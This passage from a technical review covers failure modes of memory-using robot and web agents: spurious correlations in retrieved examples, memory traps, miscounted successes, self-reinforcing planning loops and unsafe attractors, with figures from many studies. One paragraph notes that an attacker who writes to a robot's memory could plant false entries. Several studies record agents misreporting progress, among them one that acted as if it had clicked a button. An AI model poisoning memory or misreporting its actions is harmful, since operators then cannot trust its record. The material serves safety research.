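| Triggered by the state and the intended action | 48.7% | 71.3% |

With rules chosen by text similarity, the robot was slightly safer but worse at its tasks than with no rules. Sima and colleagues attribute this to the scene descriptions, which consist mostly of harmless detail, so the one hazardous detail has little effect on how the rules are ranked.

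Triggering by state depends on an accurate graph. When the software rebuilt the graph from scratch at every step, safe success fell to 40.0%, partly because a running tap disappeared from the graph when out of view. The graph's vocabulary was also designed to cover the rules in the test, so a hazard outside that vocabulary would trigger nothing.

### Causal confusion

Robots could mistake a coincidence for a cause long before they had searchable memories. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a network that learns to drive by copying a human. Its camera image includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well, so the network can learn to brake when the light is on and ignore pedestrians. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so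 the car doesn't stop. A network that never sees the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians and drives better.

The telltale sign of spurious context is that extra information improves the test score but worsens behaviour. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier simulated driving experiment in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Giving the network the car's past positions lowered its error measure on unseen recordings from 0.989 to 0.834. But the average number of interventions rose from 1.30 to 2.94, and the average number of collisions rose from 3.38 to 6.49, although the collision counts varied widely. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in the video game Pong when they added a symbol for the player's previous action to each image.

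*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the reliance on previous actions the copycat problem. An expert's next action usually resembles the last one, so repeating the last action predicts the recordings well. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands beside a bowl. The robot could learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, and would then fail in a kitchen where the two are apart.

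An intervention can separate a cause from a coincidence when recordings alone can't. If someone switches the brake light on by hand and the expert keeps driving, the light was not the reason for braking. De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could use or ignore each of n features, which gives 2ⁿ possible policies. They then searched for the best policy by asking an expert about selected situations or by running the policies and comparing their scores.

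#### The same mistake in retrieved examples

In causal confusion, the network learns a coincidental correlation during training, but retrieval can also introduce one later through the prompt. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (Tran, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) calls a memory false if what an agent infers from it works on the stored tasks but much less well on the new one. It distinguishes spurious correlations, changes of environment, and conflicts with what the model learned in training.

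One experiment created a spurious correlation by giving a small language model six film reviews as memories and attaching an exclamation mark in brackets to every positive one. The same mark was then attached to negative reviews, which a model misled by its memories would classify as positive.

The model's confidence in its answers was a poor guide to whether a false memory had misled it. Tran and colleagues instead examined the network's internal activations just before it answered. They kept the memories fixed, changed the question, and measured how far the activations moved and in which direction. When one misled and one sound case were picked at random, this method scored the misled case higher 76% to 97% of the time, depending on the kind of false memory. Using answer confidence identified the misled case 50% to 68% of the time, where 50% is chance.

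How far the model's answer moved was not enough by itself to show whether the mark had misled it. The answer should change when a negative review carries the mark, so a model that barely responds has been misled, but it should stay the same when only the mark is removed from a positive review. As with output invariance, someone has to decide in advance which changes to the review should affect the answer.

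Adding more examples strengthened whatever the model had inferred from them, even when the inference was wrong. This is a problem for robots that retrieve several memories as a precaution, since ten patrols with the lights on look like better evidence than two. However, all of these tests used text tasks such as mathematics and programming, and nobody has yet shown the effect in a robot.

### Memory traps

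An outdated memory is most dangerous when it otherwise matches the present situation. *MemoGuard* (Bhattacharjya, Ju and colleagues, July 2026) uses the term "memory trap" for a retrieved memory that closely resembles the present situation but whose remembered action is no longer valid. In its example, an inspection robot that has lost contact with its operators retrieves a memory of reaching the same target by a side path in similar visibility, but an obstacle now blocks that path.

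In their system, each memory records the mission, the situation at the time, the action taken, the conditions the action needs, and how often it has succeeded and failed. The software ranks memories by

S = 0.8 × S(surroundings) + 0.2 × S(robot)

where both similarities lie between 0 and 1. The first compares visibility, obstacles and the cost of moving. The second compares the battery level and how certain the robot is of its position. A memory with identical surroundings therefore scores at least 0.8, even if it comes from a day when the battery was full and today it is almost empty.

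#### Three checks before reuse

MemoGuard adds a program between the memory and the motors. It allows a remembered action only if the memory passes three checks:

- **Topology:** the route is open, and any alternative viewpoint the action needs is available.
- **Resources:** b − C ≥ 25, where b is the current battery level, C is the estimated cost of the action, and 25 is the reserve the robot must keep.
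- **Outcomes:** the number of recorded successes divided by the number of recorded attempts exceeds a threshold.

If a check fails, the robot uses a fallback, a small language model that picks one action from a fixed list.

#### The corridor simulator

Bhattacharjya and colleagues tested this in a simulated building with three kinds of layout, each made of locations joined by passages. The robot had to inspect a target and return to a safe point with its reserve intact. Its 11,558 memories came from earlier simulated runs. To set a trap, the experimenters altered an ordinary scenario by blocking one or more passages, cutting the starting charge by 15%, or removing the alternative viewpoint, while keeping every mission possible.

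| Policy | Ended below the reserve | Mission success | Fallback calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the top-ranked memory | 67.4% | 32.6% | 0 |
| Use it only above a similarity threshold | 67.1% | 32.7% | 0.5 |
| Reason afresh at every step | 16.5% | 83.5% | 18.6 |
| Use it only if it passes the checks | 15.8% | 84.2% | 14.6 |

The similarity threshold made almost no difference because a trap is similar by definition. Under every policy, violations and successful missions add up to almost exactly 100%, so nearly every failed mission ended with too little charge. When it used the top-ranked memory, the robot inspected its target in 80.4% of runs. It usually completed the inspection but then had too little charge to finish safely, although its battery ran completely flat in only 18.9% of runs.

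The checks performed about as well as constant reasoning and needed about a fifth fewer calls to the language model. If runs under the two policies took a similar number of steps, the robot used a memory for only about one decision in five, so much of the safety came from the fallback.

The experiment's main weakness is that its checks test much the same properties that the traps alter. The topology check tests for blocked passages and missing viewpoints, and the resource check tests for low charge. The results show that the checks catch the changes their designers had in mind, but give little evidence that they would catch others, such as a wet floor, a heavier load or a door that opens only during office hours. No trap involved an action with a bad record, so the experiment did not specifically test the outcome check.

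A real robot's software could reject the memory only if it also had data showing that the passage is blocked. If the obstacle is round a corner and the map still shows a clear route, the software accepts the memory.

Reduced charge was the hardest trap. Violations fell from 86.8% to 20.1%, compared with 17.9% under constant reasoning. Bhattacharjya and colleagues explain that this check is sensitive to errors in the estimate of how much charge an action will use. The formula as written also covers only the remembered action, so a robot with 40 units of charge could pass the check for a walk that uses 10 and then end at 20 after an equally long walk back.

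### Failures recorded as successes

The outcome check works only if successes and failures are counted accurately. Suppose one of the inspection robot's remembered actions always fails, but its success detector marks 80% of the failures as successes. The action's recorded reliability will approach 0.8, so if the threshold is 0.7, the robot will keep using it.

More experience makes this worse because the detector repeats the same mistake, which makes the record look more and more trustworthy. After ten attempts, the recorded reliability still has about a one in three chance of being 0.7 or lower, in which case the check rejects the action. After a hundred attempts, the chance is about 1%.

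In general, if an action truly succeeds with probability p, and the detector reports success for a fraction q of real successes and a fraction f of failures, the recorded reliability tends to

r = pq + (1 − p)f

With f = 0.8 and q = 0.95, r ranges only from 0.8 for an action that always fails to 0.95 for one that always succeeds, so in the long run every action passes a threshold of 0.7. If engineers have measured q and f, they can recover the true rate as p = (r − f)/(q − f), but measuring f requires correctly labelled failures.

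Qu and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether an action had succeeded by comparing images from before and after it. Over 60 attempts to pick something up, it reported 3 false successes and 4 false failures. The share of failures it missed depends on how many attempts failed. If 15 did, it missed 3 of them, or 20%.

Most of the false successes also had the same cause. The object was still on the table but looked as if it was inside the gripper. An action that always leaves the object in that position could produce a false success nearly every time, even if the detector is right about most other actions. A sensor that measures the weight in the gripper would probably catch these errors, because it doesn't depend on how the object looks to the camera.

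### Mistakes that agents copy and store again

A wrong memory can also produce new wrong memories. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin et al., 2025) found that the more closely a task resembles a retrieved record, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. If the stored output was wrong and the agent saves its new one, the memory now contains the error twice.

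One of their agents plans a car's path for the next three seconds, using recorded traffic data and one retrieved example. A plan counts as a success if it stays within an average of 2.5 metres of the correct path. The agent began with 180 correct examples and handled 2,000 cases:

| What the agent stored | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 40.5% |
| Every result | 32.5% |
| Results that a language model approved | 37.0% |
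| Results close to the correct path | 50.9% |

The agent performed worse when it stored everything than when it learned nothing. To find out whether copied errors were responsible, Xiong and colleagues reran each version with the correct path in place of the agent's own stored output. This is close to the test for compounding drift, in which an engineer corrects early errors and observes the effect on later ones. When the agent stored everything, or everything a language model approved, the gap between the original and corrected runs widened over time. With strict selection, the gap closed. This is good evidence that stored errors cause later errors, although the car never followed the planned paths, so errors could feed back only through the memory and not through the car's movement.

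A simple model shows how much such copying can raise the failure rate. Suppose an agent retrieves one record per task, stores every result, and fails 20% of the time if the record is right and 70% of the time if it is wrong. In the long run, the share w of wrong records satisfies w = 0.2 + 0.5w, so the failure rate settles at 40%, double the rate with correct records. The errors level off because the factor 0.5, which acts like the gain in the error recursion, is below one. A filter that keeps every correct result and discards 80% of the wrong ones would lower the failure rate to about 23%.

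Deleting bad memories can help, but it needs a reliable judge. Xiong and colleagues removed records that had led to poor results. In an agent that identifies network attacks, this raised accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% when they judged results against the correct answers, which a robot at work seldom has. When a language model judged the results instead, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1% because the model sometimes discarded useful records.

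#### Rules that outlive their deletion

Many agents also store general rules that a language model has inferred from past runs. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a wrong rule could return after it is deleted. While the rule is in memory, it influences what the agent does, and the agent stores a record of the run. After the rule is deleted, the language model can infer it again from that record.

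One proposal is to keep the records but write fresh rules for each task and discard them afterwards. In four comparisons on text-based household tasks and online shopping, this gave success rates 3 to 28 percentage points higher than storing the rules. The largest gap was on the household tasks with the weaker of two models, which succeeded 54.7% of the time with fresh rules and 26.7% with stored ones.

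Discarding rules clearly helped, but the evidence for the proposed cycle is weaker. Rules drawn from runs that involved a suspect rule were up to 55 percentage points more likely to be suspect themselves. Wang and colleagues note that this is only a correlation. They flagged a rule as suspect if the agent did worse on tasks where it retrieved the rule, and those tasks may have been harder. In a separate test on 30 tasks, deliberately wrong rules lowered success only from 23% to 20%, a difference of about one task, while useful rules raised it to 40%.

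An attacker who can write to a robot's memory, or influence what the robot records, could plant false entries, which would spread in the same way as accidental ones. Checking whether a remembered action is feasible now would stop some false entries, whether planted or accidental.

### Correcting a memory by looking again

A robot can go back and look at a scene again, which a text-based agent often cannot do. Kurdydyk, Palnitkar and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, tested this with a simulated flying robot that lists the objects in an outdoor scene and their positions. To produce a faulty memory, they tilted the robot's camera upwards on the first flight, or lowered the camera and turned it sideways.

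The software then searched the memory for possible errors without access to the true scene. A vision-language model checked for implausible labels and places where the images showed more objects than the memory held. A simple rule flagged areas with few observations. The robot flew back to the flagged areas with its camera pointing normally, and the software added, replaced or removed entries. It removed an entry only if the label had seemed implausible and a clear view of the spot showed no object of that kind.

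Kurdydyk and colleagues scored the memory by how well it could be used to answer 158 questions about four scenes. One type of question was which kind of object was most common in an area. One return flight raised the average score from 0.31 to 0.53 out of 1. A single flight with a normal camera scored 0.49.

New observations account for nearly all of this gain. Adding them without removing anything improved the score as much as the selective method did in the condition where both were tested (0.296 against 0.295), though it left more duplicates in memory. Flying back to the flagged areas was also only slightly better than visiting mostly unflagged ones, with gains of 0.154 and 0.147. The tilted camera had mainly caused the robot to miss objects, so that comparison is stronger evidence about filling gaps in memory than about correcting false entries.

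The experiment also avoided two difficulties of real buildings, because the robot always had its exact position and nothing in the scene moved. Any disagreement between the memory and a new image was therefore an error. In a real warehouse, a missing crate could mean that the memory is wrong, that someone has moved the crate, or that the robot is not in the aisle it has recorded. Even in the simulator, inaccurate distance measurements made the software count the same objects repeatedly. After four flights, the memory of one scene held 958 objects, compared with 152 in the reference list.

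### Does memory help on average?

Memory often improves performance greatly. In Qu and colleagues' trials with a real robot, a system with long-term memory succeeded on the first attempt 80% of the time, compared with 22% for a comparable system without it. The robot had learned, for example, to take an apple out of a bowl before lifting the bowl, and it applied this lesson to a box with an apple on top.

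Too much distrust of memory can also cause failures. Of the 19 first attempts that failed in those trials, seven involved reasoning errors by GPT-4o, most notably ignoring a useful memory that didn't seem to fit the scene. In another four, the search failed to find the relevant memory. A designer who responds to memory traps by rejecting every doubtful memory would lose some of the benefit of having memory.

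But the trials tested memory under good conditions. The experimenters froze the store during the tests, so the robot could not add new mistakes, and the entries had no time to become outdated. The scenes also closely resembled those in which the robot had learned its lessons. Xiong and colleagues' driving agent had a growing store, and the benefit depended on what the agent saved. Strict selection gained ten points over a fixed memory, while storing everything lost eight.

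An average success rate also gives every failure the same weight. Suppose that in every thousand tasks, memory prevents ten dropped apples but once sends the robot down a staircase recorded in its memory as a ramp. The success rate rises by nearly a percentage point even though the robot has become more dangerous.

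## Planning loops and self-reinforcing plans

A planner can mislead itself without any long-term memory, because its prompt usually includes the actions it has just taken and their results. One outcome is a planning loop, a repeated sequence of plans or actions that makes no progress toward the goal. The inspection robot could get stuck in at least four ways:

- **Exact repetition:** a door on its route is jammed, and the robot keeps pushing it in the same way.
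- **Oscillation between plans:** the robot sets off down the left corridor, finds a cart in the way and turns back to try the right one. Another cart blocks that corridor too. By then the first cart is out of view, so the left corridor looks like the better choice again.
- **Constant replanning:** people keep crossing the corridor, and each time the planner drops its plan and starts another. The robot never moves.
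- **Self-reinforcing plan:** the photograph of the gauge is too dark, so the robot tries again. Each attempt uses charge, and the lamp dims as the battery runs down, so the next photograph is darker still.

The first three types mainly waste time and battery charge. A self-reinforcing plan makes the situation worse with each repetition, and the worse situation leads the planner to continue. The types can overlap, since pushing a door fifty times wastes time and may also break the door. A loop of any type is an attractor if the robot falls back into it after a small disturbance.

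### A price that kept falling

The clearest example comes from software, not robotics. Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026), in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, tested agents that operate websites. One agent had to reduce a product's price by 10% on a shop's administration page. It calculated the new price correctly and typed it in, but instead of saving the change, it kept reducing the price further until it reached the 30-step limit.

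The wording of the task probably contributed. "Reduce the price by 10%" applies to the new price as well as the old one, so after each cut the page looks as if the work still has to be done. If each cut took 10% off the displayed price, ten cuts would leave about 35% of the original. An instruction to set the price to a specific figure would be safer, because repeating it would not change the result. Similarly, telling a robot to push a box to a mark on the floor would be safer than telling it to push the box 10 centimetres to the left.

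Another agent in the study had to look up a walking time on an online map. It acted as if it had already clicked the "Go" button when it hadn't, then spent the rest of the run waiting for a result.

Both agents rewrote their plan at every step. Zambrano and colleagues compared this with having one model write a plan at the start and another carry it out. On tasks that Gemini 2.5 Flash solved at least once in five runs, it succeeded in 39% of runs when it replanned at every step and in 43% to 73% with a fixed plan, depending on the plan's format. But replanning solved more of the 158 hard tasks at least once (9.5%, compared with 5.7% to 8.2%). With GPT-4.1 mini and plans written as numbered lists, the two approaches scored the same. A fixed plan may therefore prevent some loops but miss some solutions that replanning would find.

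### Actions that leave the scene unchanged

If a planner has no memory and no randomness, the same image always produces the same action. A robot that pushes a locked door and then sees the same locked door will push it forever. Randomness lets the robot escape eventually. If it repeats the action with probability r each time, the chance that it is still pushing after n more steps is rⁿ. With r = 0.9, this is about 12% after 20 steps, but with r = 0.99 it is about 82%.

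In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) studied repetition using a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle in which the position of one part can block another. The lockbox had four movable joints. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, chose which joint to move, and a robot arm attempted the move. The model had up to 20 moves to free the target joint and had to infer the hidden dependencies from which moves worked.

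o1 solved the puzzle in 8 of 10 trials with each of three kinds of input: camera images, images with depth, and a written list of the joints' true positions. Surprisingly, it was fastest with plain images. It reached 80% success within 11 steps from images but needed 15 from the perfect list, even though it misread the outcomes of about 22% of its moves from images and only 5% from the list. With ten trials per input, the step counts depend on when the eighth success happened to come, so one or two slow runs could explain the difference.

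#### False reports that helped

Zenkri and Brock suspected that the misreadings helped by breaking up repetition. They tested this with GPT-4o, another model from 2024, on a simulated lockbox. The software described the joints' positions in text but, with a set probability, misreported the outcome of the last move. They ran 30 trials at each probability.

Without false reports, GPT-4o succeeded 23.3% of the time. Success peaked at roughly two runs in three (about 2.85 times that rate) when 40% of the reported outcomes were false. A report that is wrong half the time carries no information, so at 40% the model was getting very little. The result suggests that GPT-4o used accurate reports badly, more than it supports using noisy sensors.

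A proposed explanation for the loops is that when a joint doesn't move, the model receives the same state again and has no new information to change its choice. A run counted as having a loop if it contained the same series of three or more moves at least twice. About 80% of runs without false reports had a loop, and this share fell by about a quarter when 40% of reported outcomes were false. The correlation between the share of runs with loops and the success rate was −0.69.

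That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. A successful run ends early and leaves less time for repetition, which would produce a negative correlation even if loops did no harm. The definition of a loop also includes many repeats that happen by chance. By a rough calculation, a player choosing among the four joints at random would repeat some series of three moves in about three-quarters of 20-move runs, which is close to GPT-4o's rate.

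Zenkri and Brock acknowledge that the models they used are out of date and come from a single company. They also used only one puzzle layout. The experiment makes it plausible that unchanged observations sustain loops, but it doesn't show how often this happens with current planners.

### Earlier mistakes in the prompt

Most planners' prompts include a record of what they have tried. Language models tend to continue the patterns in their prompts, so a series of failures in that record can lead a planner to repeat them, even though the record ought to help it avoid doing so.

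A model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its prompt contains its own earlier mistakes, an effect that Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Their task required no planning. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number in a dictionary it had been given, and added that number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make later turns wrong.

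Researchers tested for self-conditioning by replacing a chosen share of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones and measuring its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as they inserted more errors. This is good evidence of compounding, because the researchers controlled the earlier errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history, but they also did worse as errors increased.

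Reasoning models were an exception. Versions of Qwen3 that think before answering were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all wrong or all right. This may be because their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

#### Later tests

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect across 11 models and eight reasoning tasks. Failed attempts in the prompt lowered performance by 10% to 20%, and the new attempts tended to contain errors with a similar structure. Outside feedback on the errors did not remove the effect. Differences between the tasks may explain the apparent conflict with the Qwen3 result. A model can add a number without revisiting its earlier work, but when it retries a reasoning problem, it can follow the argument in the failed attempt.

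Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured the tendency of six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, to repeat a failed command. The experiment compared the command's probability before and after its failure was added to the prompt. Among four candidate commands, the failed one's probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54 on average. Gumaan attributes 83% of the effect simply to the command appearing in the prompt, since the probability also rose sharply when a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message.

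The effect may be much weaker in the models that plan for robots. Two of the six models never reproduced the failed command word for word as their most likely output, and within each family the larger model showed a weaker effect. A trend line through the six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters. Gumaan warns against relying on this figure, because leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 to 79 billion.

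Larger models can also mishandle a repetitive history. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave records of an agent repeating itself to models from 2024 and 2025 and asked them for the next action. In 21% to 59% of cases, depending on the model, the action contradicted the information in the prompt. Another language model judged the answers, and its scores matched human scores only about three-quarters of the time in a check on 160 sample cases from the benchmark.

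### The robot that could not dock

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes an incident from early in the project that combined a repetitive prompt with an unchanged observation. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was controlling a small wheeled robot through commands such as driving, taking a photograph and docking. The battery was running down and the charging dock malfunctioned. The model repeatedly received the same instruction to dock, and its attempts timed out.

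The first replies sensibly listed possible causes and recommended that someone check the dock and reposition the robot. The next message repeated the same instruction. By about the twentieth attempt, the replies had turned into pages of mock error messages, and later ones included a therapy session and a musical. Several replies correctly described the problem as an infinite loop but did nothing to end it.

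The planner was only part of this loop, because the surrounding system kept sending the same instruction regardless of the reply. No plan could have docked the robot if the dock was broken, and asking for help was the right response. The battery level is 19% throughout the published extracts, so they show repetition but not a visibly worsening situation. In practice, each further attempt would use charge the robot needed for anything else.

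Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce the behaviour in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt, but its replies stayed far less dramatic.

The incident was not part of the benchmark, which tests whether models can use the robot for deliveries in a home or office. In October 2025, the best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the tasks, while human operators completed 95%. Each model had only five trials per task, and all six models are now more than a year old. The paper lists five kinds of failure, including poor map reading and not waiting for people to respond, but loops are not among them. The scores are therefore weak evidence about how common loops are.

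### Replanning that comes too late

Slow replanning can itself cause a loop. In many planners, the prompt grows with every attempt, so each call takes longer. Suppose the first call takes 2 seconds, each failed plan adds 0.1 seconds to later calls, and people moving through a corridor make any plan out of date after 5 seconds. After 30 failed plans, every new plan is out of date when it arrives, and the planner has to start again.

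Liu, You and colleagues (2026), in *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck*, developed a controller called BRACE to prevent this. It places a gate in front of the planner, which opens at step t only if

τₜ = 1, Δₜ ≥ δ and κₜ ≥ ω

Here τₜ is 1 if something, such as a failed action, has triggered a request for a new plan. Δₜ is the number of steps since the last call to the planner, and κₜ is the number of steps since the plan last changed. The threshold δ sets the minimum number of steps between calls. The threshold ω sets the minimum number of steps for which the robot keeps each new plan, which reduces oscillation but also makes the robot follow a bad plan for longer. BRACE can override both thresholds after repeated failures.

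BRACE also limits the length of the prompt. A companion program, E-RECAP, shortens the prompt by removing the parts that a small network rates as least useful.

#### Faster calls

Liu and colleagues tested the combination in three simulators, each with its own deadline for a planning call. The last column gives the time within which 95% of calls finished.

| Task | Deadline | Late calls, without → with | 95% of calls finished within |
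|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation indoors | 2.5 s | 85.5% → 4.7% | 2.68 s → 2.50 s |
| Robot arms passing a shoe | 0.25 s | 100% → 50% | 1.60 s → 1.21 s |
| Eight agents at an intersection | 2.5 s | 100% → 4.7% | 8.52 s → 1.64 s |

Every run succeeded with or without BRACE, so success rates alone would not have shown the delays. The improvement in the first row is smaller than it looks, because most calls had been missing the deadline by less than 0.2 seconds and a small reduction in call time brought nearly all of them under it.

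The cause of the improvement also varied by task. In indoor navigation, E-RECAP alone reduced late calls to 3.6%, while the controller alone left them at 85.3%. In the shoe task, the controller alone halved late calls and E-RECAP alone made no difference. At the intersection, calls got faster but near-misses rose from 24.7 to 29.2 per run, although no agents collided in either condition.

A harder version of the shoe task gives better evidence that BRACE helps robots finish tasks. Success rose from 0% to 80% while planning calls per run rose from about 30 to 37, so the benefit didn't come from replanning less often.

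Delays were much longer on a real robot arm. When the arm had to pick up fruit, the slowest 5% of planning calls took at least 29 seconds without BRACE and 23 seconds with it. In 23 seconds, a person can walk about 30 metres. The arm succeeded in 6 of 25 attempts without BRACE and in 10 of 25 with it.

#### How soon to react to a deadlock

BRACE also checks for signs of a deadlock over the last w steps. Liu and colleagues varied w and the two thresholds in a simplified environment, where success depends mainly on resolving deadlocks and avoiding needless changes of plan.

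| Controller | Cooldown δ | Commitment ω | Window w | Success | Calls per run | Deadlocks per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No BRACE | – | – | – | 5.0% | 167 | 158 |
| BRACE | 0 | 0 | 1 | 98.3% | 14 | 0 |
| BRACE | 0 | 0 | 3 | 25.0% | 96 | 88 |
| BRACE | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6.7% | 160 | 155 |
| BRACE | 3 | 0 | 1 | 81.7% | 23 | 11 |
| BRACE | 0 | 2 | 1 | 75.0% | 24 | 15 |
| BRACE | 3 | 2 | 1 | 78.3% | 22 | 12 |

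Liu and colleagues credit the high success to small cooldown and commitment periods. But both thresholds were zero in the best row, so neither could have blocked a call. Raising either lowered success. The difference between 98.3% and 25.0% came from the window alone, which suggests a quick response to deadlock matters more here than spacing out the calls.

The size of this gain probably won't carry over to a real building, because the test environment isolates the problem the controller is meant to solve. A detector that reacts to a single suspicious step would also raise more false alarms on a robot with noisy sensors.

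### What it costs to break a loop

#### Step limits and duplicate detection

A step limit eventually ends any loop, but it can allow a lot of damage first. The price-cutting agent used all 30 of its steps. A limit low enough to stop it after three cuts would also end most useful tasks early. Stopping a robot can also be unsafe, since it may be standing in a doorway or holding a hot pan.

Duplicate detection compares each new action with recent ones. It would quickly catch a robot repeatedly pushing a jammed door, but it could miss an agent repeatedly cutting a price, because each cut produces a different number. A looser comparison would catch more loops but also flag more legitimate repetition, such as climbing a staircase.

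The right number of retries depends on why an action failed. Suppose half of the closed doors on the inspection robot's route are locked, and the others are stiff and open with probability 0.3 at each push. After n failed pushes, the chance that a door is only stiff is

0.7ⁿ / (1 + 0.7ⁿ)

The probability that the door is stiff rather than locked is about 26% after three failed pushes and 3% after ten. The chance that the next push works therefore falls from 15% at the start to 8% after three failures and below 1% after ten. A robot that gives up after three pushes opens 66% of the stiff doors. Allowing ten pushes raises this to 97%, but the robot then wastes ten pushes on every locked door.

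Real agents recover from many errors without help. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error recovered unaided from 56.8% of later errors, and from 76.0% when the later error was of the same type as the first. A monitor that stopped them at the first sign of trouble would have prevented these recoveries. The rate may be lower for agents in general, since these had already shown that they could recover.

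Even a poor plan can work if the robot repeats it. In one Butter-Bench task, the robot could travel at most 4 metres per command, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached the kitchen in three of five trials. Sharrock and colleagues attribute these successes to luck. The models kept choosing targets in a straight line, ignoring walls, and the failed attempts happened to move the robot round a corner until the kitchen was within range.

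#### Progress checks

A progress check compares the agent's situation with its goal instead of comparing its actions with one another. If the software had calculated the target price once at the start, it could have raised an alarm at the second cut, which moved the price away from the target. The Sentry in HiMe similarly checks whether the robot arm's current subgoal is complete or no longer valid.

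The inspection robot's software could raise an alarm if the remaining distance to the gauge hasn't fallen over the last k steps. But some good plans begin by moving away from the goal. If the robot has to back up for ten steps to get round a cart, a check with k = 5 would interrupt it. A larger k allows the detour but also lets a real loop run for longer. The check also depends on an accurate measure of progress, and a detector that mistakes failures for successes would let the loop continue.

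#### Injected variation

The false reports in the lockbox experiment injected variation, but they would be a bad remedy for a working robot because they could corrupt its memory and its estimate of where things are. It is safer to keep the observations accurate and vary the choice of action, for example by having the planner propose several options and excluding the one that just failed.

Varying actions is also risky near a hazard, because an unfamiliar action may be worse than a useless one. Even a reasonable extra movement can be dangerous. In tests by Sharrock and colleagues, a model moved the robot closer to some stairs to photograph them as a warning, and the robot drove off the edge.

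#### Changing the record of the failure

Since failed commands in the prompt can encourage repetition, another option is to change how the prompt records them. Gumaan found that an instruction not to repeat failed commands did not reduce repetition, but replacing the command with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. Blocking the exact wording also works, but the block should end when the situation changes, because a robot may need the same command again, for example after someone unlocks a door.

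Deleting the failed attempt and starting again caused the most repetition. It made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because it restored the prompt that had produced the failure. But Sinha and colleagues found that removing the history helped models that don't reason before answering. In their task, each turn brought a new word, so the model never received exactly the same prompt twice.

A corrected history can also hide an error that still exists in the environment. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over from software agents that had entered a wrong value partway through a task. With the original history, the new model got 50% of the next few values right. When the experimenters rewrote the history to show the correct value but left the wrong one in place, accuracy fell to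 44%.

In a second test, a database change had not taken effect. The models completed 45% of tasks when the record showed the failure and 28% when it falsely showed success. A robot could have the same problem if its record lists a door as open when it is still shut.

Pakhomov and colleagues got better results by leaving the error in the history and adding a message that identified it and gave the correct value. The models then got 66% of the next values right, compared with 51% after an uninformative message of the same length. The apparent source of the text may matter too. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that models rarely point out an error in their own reasoning but do so much more often when the same words appear to come from a user or a tool. The final answers didn't improve, because the models often corrected the errors silently anyway.

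## Unsafe attractors: when drift settles in a dangerous state

An attractor can be a single state or a cycle of states, and the starting states that lead to it form its basin of attraction. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a nudge, so the bottom is the attractor and the area inside the rim is the basin.

An embodied agent's state has to include more than the position of its body. We can write it as x = (s, M, p), where s is the world (including the robot and its battery), M is the memory and p is the current plan. Each cycle updates x. Two robots at the same spot in the same corridor can end up in different places if one has a false note in memory.

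An attractor is unsafe if it contains a dangerous state, such as a robot stranded and blocking a fire exit. Many attractors are useful, such as the middle of a corridor when a controller keeps steering a robot back to it. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports that once policies with an internal memory had learned a task, they settled into a regular cycle of world and memory states and returned to it after a disturbance.

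A stable agent is therefore not necessarily safe. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's run as stable if its expected distance from the goal never increases. By this definition, a robot that pushes the same locked door forever is stable, because its distance from the goal stays constant.

### Patterns that resemble attractors

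A flat battery is an absorbing state, so the robot can't leave it unaided. But an absorbing state doesn't have to draw the robot in from nearby states. A robot with 2% charge will still dock if it is next to its dock. One way to investigate why a robot ran flat is to recharge it where it stopped. If it then returns to its dock, the flat battery was only the end of one bad run. If it runs flat again in the same way, something in the world, the memory or the plan is drawing it back to that state.

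In a long transient, the robot passes slowly through a bad state and eventually leaves without help. A one-off accident can end just as badly as an attractor, but a slightly different start would have avoided it. For example, a robot that slips on a wet step and falls might have walked past safely if its foot had landed two centimetres to the side.

Some loops last only until something disturbs them. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) describes a robot on a grid with two equally long routes to its goal. Rounding errors make the planner choose a different first step at every cycle. Moving the robot one cell along either route would break the tie.

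Howard's other example is a loop that is harder to disrupt. The robot always moves to the neighbouring cell with the lowest learned "fear" value. Cell A has a value of 0.1 and its neighbours have 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, so the robot moves to the 0.3 cell, B. B's other neighbours have values of 0.4, so the robot moves back to A. Even if all of these values were off by up to 0.1, the robot would make the same moves. Howard calls this kind of loop a "local attractor" and notes that a small penalty for undoing the last move would end it. He constructed the example by hand, so it shows that robots can get trapped this way but not how often they do.

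### A threshold between recovery and commitment

A one-line equation can show how an agent that usually recovers from errors can also get stuck in one. It is only an illustration and doesn't come from data on any robot. Let e measure how far the agent has committed to a wrong plan, from 0 for correct operation to 1 for full commitment. Each cycle replaces e with

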